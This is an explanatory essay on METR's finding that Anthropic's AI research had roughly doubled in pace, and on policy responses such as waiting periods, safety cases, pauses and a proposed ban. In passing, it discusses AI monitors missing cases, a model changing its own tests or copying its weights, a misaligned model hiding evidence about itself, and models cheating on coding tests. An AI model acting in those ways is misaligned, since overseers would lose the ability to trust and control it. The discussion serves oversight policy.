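METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Anthropic gave it test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys and forecasts. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded some particularly sensitive topics. It worked closely with two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration.

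Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on the company's index at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, the Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani quote METR as saying that the models had made as much progress in a year as in the previous two.

Overall, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times that rate. This range is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only the scatter in the scores, not the possibility that the index measures the wrong things.

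METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, with great uncertainty. People still directed the research, and staff told METR that AI contributed mostly by assisting them. METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more. But according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR as finding that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

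METR also looked for anything that might halt progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of chips for experiments, and found no strong evidence of an obstacle. However, its view changed several times as new information came in, and it was not confident in the result.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the most obvious explanation other than AI, had not caused the acceleration. It could also look for other explanations using its data on staffing and on who had contributed which advances, although the public can't follow most of that work.

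If the pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without the extra help from AI. If the pace rose only to 1.3, the same 80% would mean that AI added 0.24, far short of a doubling. The share due to AI is therefore hard to interpret without a reliable figure for the total increase.

Even with perfect data, there may be no single correct figure for AI's share of a speedup. Suppose better AI makes research 1.6 times as fast and extra chips make it 1.25 times as fast, together doubling the pace. Without the better AI, the pace would fall from 2 times the original to 1.25 times, a loss of 75% of the increase. Without the extra chips, it would fall to 1.6 times, a loss of 40%. The shares add up to 115% because each cause makes the other more effective.

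Dean Ball objects that AI companies have also greatly increased the computing power they use to run models. Mint reported that in August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Each agent adds AI labour but also needs chips to run. If Anthropic is going faster because it can afford more agents, the acceleration will last only while its budget keeps growing. But if the agents have become better researchers, they can help build even better agents. METR's finding about training compute doesn't show which is happening, because training compute doesn't include the computing power used to run agents.

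METR accepted that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. One possible cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step. Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress had sped up compared with a single straight trend since 2023. Two separate trends fitted those measures best, with reasoning models improving roughly two to three times as fast as other models. Several other curves also fitted well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a precise rate.

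Reasoning models don't explain an acceleration in October 2025 very well, since Anthropic had released its first one in February of that year. They may explain why the period from March 2024 to October 2025 looks slow, because for most of that time Anthropic's public models were either non-reasoning models or early reasoning models.

### Why twelvefold productivity is weak evidence

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Users of the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and individual gains don't equal the company's overall gain.

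A researcher might spend half her week writing code and half waiting for experiments to finish. If AI makes the coding 12 times as fast, the week's work still takes 54% of a week, so she gets less than twice as much done. Asked how much AI speeds up her work, she could honestly answer "12 times" if she was thinking about coding. She may also be counting work she would never have done by hand. An agent that draws a chart in five minutes instead of an hour is 12 times as fast, but the gain is small if the chart wasn't worth an hour.

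Anthropic had published a similar figure in the spring, from a survey in which staff estimated a fourfold productivity gain with Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked what staff had been asked and how long they had spent answering. It argued that if Anthropic didn't find the survey very meaningful, the company should say so or leave such surveys out of its system cards. It also called for the company's leaders to give their own estimates and define precisely what they were estimating.

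Experiments can measure how AI affects developers' speed without relying on their own estimates. In early 2025, METR gave experienced open-source developers real tasks and decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

In February 2026, however, METR estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for developers who had returned from the first experiment and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR suspected that the true benefit was larger, because the developers and tasks that gained most from AI were often missing from the experiment. Developers who depend on AI all day have little reason to join a trial that takes it away half the time, so it gets harder to measure AI's benefit this way as AI becomes more useful.

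Counts of code are harder to inflate by wishful thinking. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to this figure. If each line was as valuable as before, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. Others at METR disagreed.

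How much extra code speeds up research depends heavily on the assumptions. If coding and everything else contribute equally to research, and extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, research output might grow with the square root of the amount of code, so eight times as much code would give about 2.8 times as much research. But if every hour of coding requires an hour of other work that AI cannot speed up, even instant coding could at most double the output of useful code. If the amount of code still rose eightfold, either coding had been much more than half of the job or much of the new code contributed little.

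One reader of Kwa's note described something like the second case. Easier coding let the reader's team test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. Anthropic could check for this by following a sample of merged code for six months and recording how much of it went into a successful experiment or a released model. That would take more effort than a Slack poll, but it would measure something closer to research.

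The surveys and code counts are consistent with METR's estimate that progress has doubled, but also with a much smaller acceleration, so they add little support for the estimate.

### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Their agreement let Anthropic remove anything that was not already public, which it used to take out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose where they depended on missing material. Anthropic also refused a small number of requests for data. METR acknowledged that, as a result, the public had to rely on METR's judgement much more than was ideal.

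McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He defended the decision, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". The second reason is serious, because if a new training method caused part of the acceleration, explaining it in public could spread the acceleration to every other company. But a company could also give that reason for hiding evidence its critics could use, and readers can't tell from a redaction which kind of information was removed.

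Mowshowitz takes the missing pages as a sign that METR has a stronger case than it could show. That may be right, since METR had seen them and still concluded that progress had probably doubled. But METR said that much of this evidence could support several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit it together. Publishing it might have made the case look stronger or more confusing.

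METR takes donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it depends on them for access and for free use of their models, which gives it some reason to avoid offending them. Even so, after reading both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, METR published its finding that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Nobody could have discovered this from the public version alone.

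### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

METR's figure of 1.9 is just below two, and its confidence interval extends well to either side, so whether the threshold was reached depends partly on the burden of proof. If a company has to act only once the whole interval is above two, Anthropic could have carried on, because the lower end was 1.5. If it has to act unless it can rule out a doubling, the speed condition was met by November at the latest. It was arguably met in April, when Anthropic's own calculations gave results from 1.86 to more than four, although the company would still have had to consider whether AI was the cause.

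Waiting for proof of a doubling usually means acting late, but acting whenever nobody can rule one out causes more false alarms, especially when there are few models to compare. Whoever sets the threshold should therefore also decide in advance how strong the evidence must be.

Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, based on her colleagues' report and the company's policy. Anthropic was more cautious, telling investors in an amended prospectus for its planned share offering that it "may imminently meet" its definition, UA.News reported. The same document contains Anthropic's admission about missing past acceleration.

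Companies fill prospectuses with warnings, partly so investors can't later claim nobody told them. A statement that something "may" happen is therefore fairly weak evidence. The admission about past failures is better evidence because it describes something that had already happened.

On the day METR published, McCandlish promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its own policy. Later that month, Zinner reported, the company declared the threshold met. This declaration is easily confused with a claim about full recursive self-improvement. By 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) was listing a TechCrunch headline that said Anthropic had warned it was very close to self-building AI. But a company can double its pace while people still choose the experiments and combine the results, and METR found roughly that.

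There are good reasons to think METR's estimate is too high. Anthropic's index consists largely of tasks that are easy to check, which developers can train models to do by rewarding correct answers. Progress may have been slower in work that depends on judgement. Naam's figures on OpenAI's real research tasks suggest this, although they come from a different company.

The period before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If the normal rate had been 20 points a year instead of 15.5, Anthropic's April calculation would have given an acceleration of 1.44 times instead of 1.86. Anthropic partly guards against this by also requiring a comparison with its fastest earlier progress made without much help from AI.

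METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of its text on uncutnews.ch, lists signs that some growth rates had recently risen again and notes that the index has sometimes understated improvements in real use.

On balance, a doubling was likely enough to justify acting on a warning threshold, but METR had not proved it. The evidence is much weaker for predictions that full automation is close. Mowshowitz considers full recursive self-improvement possible within a year if one simply extends the trend. Todd extended Anthropic's automation figures and got near-full automation by the end of 2027. But two readings six months apart can't show whether the next tasks will be as easy to automate as the last. Anthropic concedes that no standard method exists for such measurements and that having AI grade AI's work is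 risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

### Why the warning came late

METR's comparison dates the faster pace from October 2025. METR started investigating ten months later and published three months after that. In those thirteen months, Anthropic made as much progress as it would have made in about two years at the old rate. With a four-month doubling time, a year contains three doublings, so if detection alone took a year, the trigger would have to be set at 12.5% of the critical level.

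Some of the delay was unavoidable. If progress doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, models gain an extra 1.25 points a month, so a gap as large as the one between Mythos Preview and the old trend would take almost five months to appear. Even then, one lucky model could have produced that gap. People also weren't expecting an acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that the result surprised METR's team, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an acceleration of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. A second study should be quicker, because METR now has a method and earlier scores for comparison.

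Outsiders also could not judge the pace of development from the public models alone. Mowshowitz thinks that someone who saw only those models could argue for a single jump at Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace. The evidence against this came from internal models that METR knew as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which Anthropic finished training between July and October. When a company delays a release to make a model safer, it also delays outside measurement of the model, which may already be working on its successor. A trigger for recursive AI development should therefore apply from the day training ends.

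People who trust ordinary correction can fairly point out that the late warning did no known irreversible harm. Anthropic invited METR in, METR published an inconvenient finding, and the company declared its threshold met within weeks. This would be harder to repeat at a company that refused access, and METR's study covered only Anthropic. For supporters of a ban, the case is discouraging because even a developer that wanted to find out, and had all the data, did not always recognise that its own research had sped up.

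Anthropic also had to judge itself at almost every stage. It built the index, chose which results to publish, rated how much work Claude led, and decided whether the definition applied. Its checks on the agents depend on AI. An automated system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity a week for further automated review, and people see roughly 50 of the most serious. If the automated reviewers have the same blind spot as the agents, those 50 may not include the cases that matter.

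Outsiders can test a monitoring system by trying to get past it. METR's *Featured Research* lists one such test at Anthropic in March 2026. By August, Claude was leading far more of the company's research, so a system that passed in March would need to be tested again.

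## Deciding what happens at the threshold and making it binding

Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for accelerating AI research, but the policy it had adopted in February did not require it to slow down. According to Mowshowitz, the policy called for ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of the company's own AI development, alignment tests, stronger internal attempts to break its safeguards, and published risk reports. He objected that none of these measures addresses a rapid gain in capability, the danger the threshold is meant to detect.

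The possible responses differ mainly in what has to happen before the work can go on:

| Response | What the developer has to do | What lets the work go on |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Publish its evidence or send it to a regulator | Nothing, because the work never stops |
| Outside evaluators | Let them see its staff, systems and training | Nothing, because the work never stops |
| Safety case | Show that the next step is safe enough before taking it | Someone accepts the argument |
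| Waiting period | Keep a new model away from capability research | The calendar, unless someone extends the wait |
| Pause | Stop training, or stop capability research | Conditions set in advance, or the developer's own decision |
| Ban | Build nothing beyond a certain line | A new law |

### Reports, evaluators and safety cases

Reports are the easiest response to require and to ignore. Anthropic's policy calls for one every three to six months, with an update within 30 days if the company realises that an internal model needs one. If a generation takes 60 days, the successor could be half built by the time the update arrives. Holden Karnofsky, who wrote about AI policy for the Carnegie Endowment before joining Anthropic, thinks it helps that these reports can't block anything, because staff are then more likely to make them honest and complete. He may be right, but some other mechanism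 then has to be able to block development.

Outside evaluators can check whether the reports are true. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that every frontier company give a team from an organisation such as METR the same kind of access as an employee. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to this immediately. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day to "do the same", according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026).

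Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Access wasn't enough at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors found serious weaknesses before it collapsed in 2023 but didn't make the bank fix them in time. An evaluator who sees a dangerous training run can report it, but somebody else needs the power to stop it.

A safety case requires the developer to show that the next step is safe enough before taking it. In September, Amodei suggested such checkpoints for models that reach a given level of capability. By the end of November, he wanted a law that would block the training or deployment of these models unless their safety had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he proposed no figures and would leave a qualified agency to set the levels. On the same day, OpenAI called for developers to demonstrate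 adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

The obvious difficulty is who judges the case. Anthropic's February policy relies on the company making a "strong argument" that it has controlled a risk, and Mowshowitz pointed out that the company itself presumably decides whether it has made one. An independent judge would help, but Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project think that judging models case by case will still fail, because nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. In an essay quoted by Common Dreams (2026), they warn that companies will probably "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

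Their objection is strongest when a safety case depends on a model's motives. A developer could avoid some of this uncertainty by arguing from what the model can do inside the company. If it can't start a training run, change its own tests or copy its weights, the case depends less on whether it wants to. But these limits make the model less useful for research, so a developer has a reason to loosen them.

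### How a waiting period works

A waiting period avoids most of these judgements by applying to every model that is capable enough. Amodei proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. For the first 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He recommends that the law set a period of 60 to 90 days, during which no company could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve later ones. A qualified agency could extend this period. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's rule exempts work on security, alignment and safety once the company has cleared the model for internal use.

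The arithmetic is simple if each model has to finish its wait before work on its successor starts. If building the successor then takes *b* days and the wait lasts *w* days, the number of generations in a year is

365 ÷ (*b* + *w*).

The table uses 75 days for the proposed law, the middle of Amodei's range.

| Days to build the next model | Generations a year without a wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
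|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 60 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 52 | 17 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 365 | 24 | 4.8 |

If a generation takes 60 days to build, Anthropic's 14-day wait slows the loop by 19%, and a 75-day wait would slow it by 56%. If building took only a week, the same waits would slow the loop by 67% and 91%. The rule therefore slows a developer whose research is accelerating out of control much more than it slows a developer that builds models slowly. However short the building time becomes, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 75-day wait allows about five.

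This explains why Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. If Ord is right that growth can't become infinite unless the time between generations falls towards zero, any fixed wait rules out infinite growth. In Burtsev's terms, the wait lengthens the delay in the loop but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, so improvements still build on each other, but more slowly. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of 60 days, the extra capability from an improvement takes at least seven and a half months to double. Adding 75 days to the delay raises that to about 17 months.

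A waiting period also doesn't limit how much better each generation is. If every new model were three times as good at research as the last, five new generations in a year would produce a model 243 times as good as the one at the start of the year. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that nothing in Amodei's proposals would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today". That is correct for the waiting period alone. Amodei would answer that he also wants capability thresholds, which could stop a single very large jump.

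In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Olle Häggström (2026) makes the simpler objection that 14-day waits add little delay. If six more generations take AI beyond the point where Anthropic can stop it, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay this by 84 days. Waiting 75 days at each would delay it by 450 days, or about 15 months.

The shorter wait is also small compared with Amodei's own aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to work on alignment. To gain one year from waits alone, Anthropic would need 26 waits of 14 days or five of 75 days. Anthropic calls its version a first small step, and Amodei argues that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, according to The Straits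 Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

The delay is useful only if it gives people enough time to find problems. A 14-day wait is longer than the nine days OpenAI took to trace the Hugging Face breach, but much shorter than the six to eleven weeks it took to learn of the Australian intrusion. A 90-day wait would have been longer than both. But a fault that stays hidden until a model works on its successor might not show up during a wait of any length.

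### What the arithmetic leaves out

The calculation assumes that work on the successor stops during the wait, but the previous model can continue it. Suppose the new model does research 1.5 times as fast as the old one and would need 60 days to build the successor. During a 75-day wait, the old model does as much as the new one would have done in 50 days. The new model then finishes in ten days, so the generation takes 85 days instead of the 135 it would have taken if work had stopped. The slowdown is 29%, roughly half the figure in the simple calculation. Under the same assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day wait would slow the loop by only about 7%.

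If the new model were only 25% faster, the old one would finish the successor on the last day of the wait, before the new model could work on it. If the new model were five times as fast, the 75-day wait would slow the loop by 50%, close to the original 56%. The waiting period therefore slows the loop more when a new model is a bigger improvement, which is when people most need time to study it.

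Companies can also work in parallel, for example by running two lines of models, with one active while the other waits. Each line would comply with the rule, but ideas would pass between them through people and shared code. The limit of 26 or five a year would then apply only to how often improvements can pass along a chain of new models, each helping to build the next, and not to how many models the company makes.

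The wait may also overlap with work the company has to do anyway. If a new model must pass ten days of security checks before anyone may use it internally, a 14-day wait adds only four days. If the next training run is under way and needs another three months on the chips, keeping the new model out of capability research for two weeks might barely delay the company's work.

A rule that applies only to a model with "significantly greater capabilities" needs a definition of significant. A company could make ten upgrades of 5% each, none of them significant, and end up with a model 63% better than the one it started with. The law could prevent this by requiring that each model be compared with the last one that completed a waiting period. It would also have to specify when training ends, because developers save usable copies of a model throughout training and may keep adjusting it for months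 afterward.

The exemption for safety research is harder to tighten because safety work can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI follow people's intentions, and it later helped make chatbots commercially successful. A company that teaches its model to stop cheating on coding tests has made it safer, and probably better at coding too. Mathur reports that Claude is helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own versions. This is security work, but it could also give later research better tools.

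Without the exemption, though, developers would have to study a new model without its help while older models kept improving its successor. Outside evaluators could review a list of exempt projects and ask whether each would still be worth doing if it made no model more capable. They should also check what access the projects need. A misaligned model first used for safety research would have a good opportunity to hide evidence about itself, so Anthropic's requirement to clear a model before it does this work is important.

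Amodei acknowledged in September that limits on using AI to improve AI might be easier to get around than tests of how a model behaves, according to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI*. But the basic rule is fairly easy to check from inside the company. An evaluator needs to know when training finished and which projects the model has worked on since, and the company can record both automatically. Checking this takes much less expertise than judging a safety case.

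### Whether one company should stop alone

A pause goes further because it also stops the older models from improving their successors. Anthropic took a small step in this direction when it delayed the start of its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. Amodei attributed the delay to higher safety standards, not an incident. He called it very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, with more than 100 to follow, and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This work answers the old objection that nobody would know what to do with extra time, although fixing security problems is better evidence that Anthropic's computers are safer than that its models are.

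Amodei still rejects a general halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks that people can build AI safely, that it will bring great benefits, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Others want companies to stop regardless of what their rivals do. The blogger Scott Alexander named this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", and argued against it.

Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's case in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Alexander's first choice is an internationally agreed pause, but he doubts it will happen. If it doesn't, he wants the companies that care most about alignment to be ahead, so that they can use their lead to make AI safe. Persuading those companies to stop, or their most careful employees to leave, would make this second plan much less likely to work.

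Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replies in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this is much the same as openly racing for dominance. In both cases, a group that believes it is the good side builds something dangerous as fast as it can, to have it before anyone worse does. Every company can tell itself that it is the good side. Alexander's plan also requires the leader to recognise when to stop accelerating and start using up its lead, and Anthropic has admitted that it didn't always notice its own acceleration.

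Geoffrey Irving's *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) proposes a compromise between these positions. One company announces that it has stopped capability research, on terms that suit its own organisation, and invites others to follow. It moves its researchers to alignment and products instead of dismissing them. If nobody else stops, it resumes training, so it risks losing a few months rather than its place in the industry. Irving admits that such a plan is not always easier to agree on than a simple pause, because it requires companies to act on ambiguous evidence about each other, which they rarely do.

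Events in late 2026 give Irving's plan modest support. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models at what it called a "real competitive cost", and resumed without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed its next model two months later, for its own reasons. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Nobody had agreed on what would count as following another company's pause, and defining this would take the most work of any part of Irving's plan.

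### The case for a ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the banned systems include any that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so, and any that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. All advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place. A company that broke the law could be dissolved, and a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. Casar said the bill would also immediately halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

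Supporters of a ban have a good answer to nearly every difficulty with thresholds. If nobody knows where the point of no return is, people can't choose a safe distance from it. Häggström compares this to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. A driver who can't see the edge should stop the car, not just slow down as Amodei wants to. A ban also doesn't depend on a company's forecast of its own progress, and it removes the commercial reward for interpreting a rule generously. Some of the people closest to the work agree. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

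But a permanent ban on superintelligence also sets a threshold, because someone has to decide whether a system "can easily be modified" to match people across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' press release instead describes AI that exceeds people in most domains. Many of today's systems might break the law under the first wording but not the second. If the regulator discovered a prohibited system only after a company had built it, the ban would have failed in the way its supporters fear thresholds will.

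The bill's temporary pause is less vulnerable to this problem because it would begin immediately, while AI is still well below superintelligence. But development could restart once the agency was ready, even if no one had solved alignment. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, set a stricter condition in its public statement of October 2025, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike a waiting period, which ends after a set number of days, this prohibition would stay in place for as long as scientists didn't know how to do the work safely.

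A ban in one country also leaves other countries free to continue, so the bill would make international agreements a goal of American policy. The bill is unlikely to pass soon. Republicans controlled Congress when Sanders and Casar introduced it, and President Trump had just told the United Nations that his government would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

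### Incumbents and unchecked regulators

Opponents of limits think that even Amodei's proposals would give too much power to the wrong people. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that leading companies can afford many lawyers, so rules for frontier AI let those companies write the terms and then shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

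Amodei's law would apply only to companies at the frontier, so small developers would be exempt until they reach it. After that, the cost of compliance could put them at a disadvantage to larger companies. If testing and evaluators cost $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% for one with $500 million. A regulator could reduce the larger company's advantage by paying for the tests from a levy based on revenue.

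A waiting period may help smaller rivals. While the leader's new model is on hold, a company with a less capable model can keep using its own for research and perhaps catch up. The leader loses the most because the waiting period applies most to its model. This weakens the objection that the rule entrenches incumbents, but it also gives them a reason to oppose it.

Le Pogam's point about officials is harder to dismiss, because Amodei's proposed regulators could stop a company from training a model, using it internally or selling it. A government could threaten to use that power against a company that had criticised it or refused a military contract. Mowshowitz, who generally wants stronger rules, also sees a danger that officials could use an arbitrary veto as leverage. Courts can review such decisions, but a company might lose months before it won.

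This favours rules that leave officials little to decide. A fixed wait starts and ends on known dates, so a regulator can't easily change its length to help a friend or hurt an enemy. Amodei's version loses some of this advantage because it lets an agency extend the wait substantially. A law could require the agency to give its evidence, limit each extension to perhaps 30 days, and let a court hear an appeal during the first extension.

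### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities grew faster than it could put the necessary safeguards in place. It dropped the promise in February 2026. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should have to do.

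According to Mowshowitz, the new policy holds Anthropic to its full safety standard only when it has a significant lead. If its competitors have strong safeguards, Anthropic will at least try to match them. The policy is unclear about what happens when a strong competitor has weak safeguards and Anthropic has no significant lead, which Mowshowitz considers the most likely situation. Amodei describes American companies as rarely more than a few months apart, which suggests that Mowshowitz is right and that the full standard would hardly ever apply.

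Anthropic's reasoning has some merit, because a promise made in 2023 could not take account of who would be competing in 2026. But the company knew from the start that it would have competitors. People relied on the promise when deciding where to work and what rules to support, and it put pressure on other developers to make similar promises. Mowshowitz adds that the new policy no longer requires Anthropic to stay physically able to pause, so a future decision to stop might be harder to carry out.

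Mowshowitz reprinted an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, in which Amodei defended the change. He said the company needed flexibility and pointed to sacrifices it had made voluntarily. It held back its Mythos models from general release for months and probably gave up much of its lead. The delay to its next model in November supports his point, since the policy didn't require that either. However, Diario TI notes that he presents the November measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices for safety, but outsiders can't predict when it will do so next.

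### Promises that can be revised

The 2023 promise was an early example of an if-then commitment, an idea Karnofsky did much to popularise in 2024. Such a commitment specifies a capability, such as being able to help an amateur build a biological weapon, and the safeguards that must be in place when a model has it. If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays development or release. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on such a commitment, because it requires little of developers until the capability appears.

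Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defended the vagueness of companies' early commitments. Mature industries base their safety rules on long research, but doing the same for AI could easily take decades. He wanted companies to treat their commitments like the first release of a product and keep testing and improving them. He argued that critics should worry less about a lack of rigour and more about whether companies revise their policies often and resolve the questions they have listed.

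This is sensible advice for measurements and tests, which are bound to improve, but it works badly for deciding what happens when a threshold is crossed. A company learns most about what it would lose by pausing when the pause is about to begin, so a policy it can revise at any time is most likely to change just when it would start to constrain the company. Karnofsky thinks the February rewrite preserved the purposes of the original policy, including pressure on the company to reduce risk. Mowshowitz disagrees, and says he will use the word "commitment" without irony once Anthropic has a slower and clearer procedure for changing one.

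A company could fairly easily adopt a rule that lets it tighten a threshold immediately but loosen one only after six months' public notice. With a four-month doubling time, the measured quantity would grow about 2.8-fold during the notice period, so the company couldn't loosen a threshold in time if it was about to reach it. It would have to decide earlier, when it knew less about who would gain from the change. This still depends on the company keeping its own rule, so only a contract or a law would make it reliable.

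An agreement between companies would remove the fear that rivals will continue, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei wants governments to grant narrow exemptions for safety. OpenAI's proposal of 30 November also relies on standards shared between companies. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal gives governments no specific role and doesn't say who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so Anthropic and OpenAI agree on more than they did a year earlier, though they differ on who should enforce those limits.

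### Which rules reach inside the company

Most rules for products apply when a company sells something, which may be too late for recursive AI development.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. The law gives the state no power to halt a training run. The highest fine is $1 million per violation, less than a millionth of Anthropic's valuation of roughly $1.3 trillion in late November. New York's RAISE Act also relies mainly on disclosure, and requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours.

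Another weakness of SB 53 is that it makes companies follow frameworks they write themselves, so a company that promises more can break the law in more ways. Calvin accuses Anthropic of responding with a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework", which he says contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends this too as a matter of flexibility. If Calvin is right, the framework that the state can enforce leaves out internal deployment, the stage at which recursive development takes place. A legislature could prevent this by writing a minimum standard into the law.

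The EU's AI Act is less clear about internal use. It generally excludes research and development on a model before it reaches the market. Its recitals, which explain how to read the law, also exclude a developer's use of its own model for purely internal processes, as long as these aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company could claim that AI research falls within this exception. The EU could reply that the research is essential to next year's product, but no court has settled the question. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap for companies that signed it, because it calls for tests during development.

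The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. It could make internal checks more common, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Amodei's November proposals go further. He wants risk assessments for models that companies use only internally, compulsory outside tests, and measures to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally, as Diario TI explains, and regulators could block either step.

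None of this is law yet, and some people doubt that Anthropic will help pass it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, an organisation that studies AI law, praised the essay but said the company had promoted only one federal bill. That bill, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has conceded that Anthropic could have handled the draft better. He now says that federal law should set a minimum and leave states free to demand more, and that passing as much of his plan as possible will be one of his top priorities. Bullock suggested a fair test, in which somebody writes the bill that the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

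### Rivalry between states

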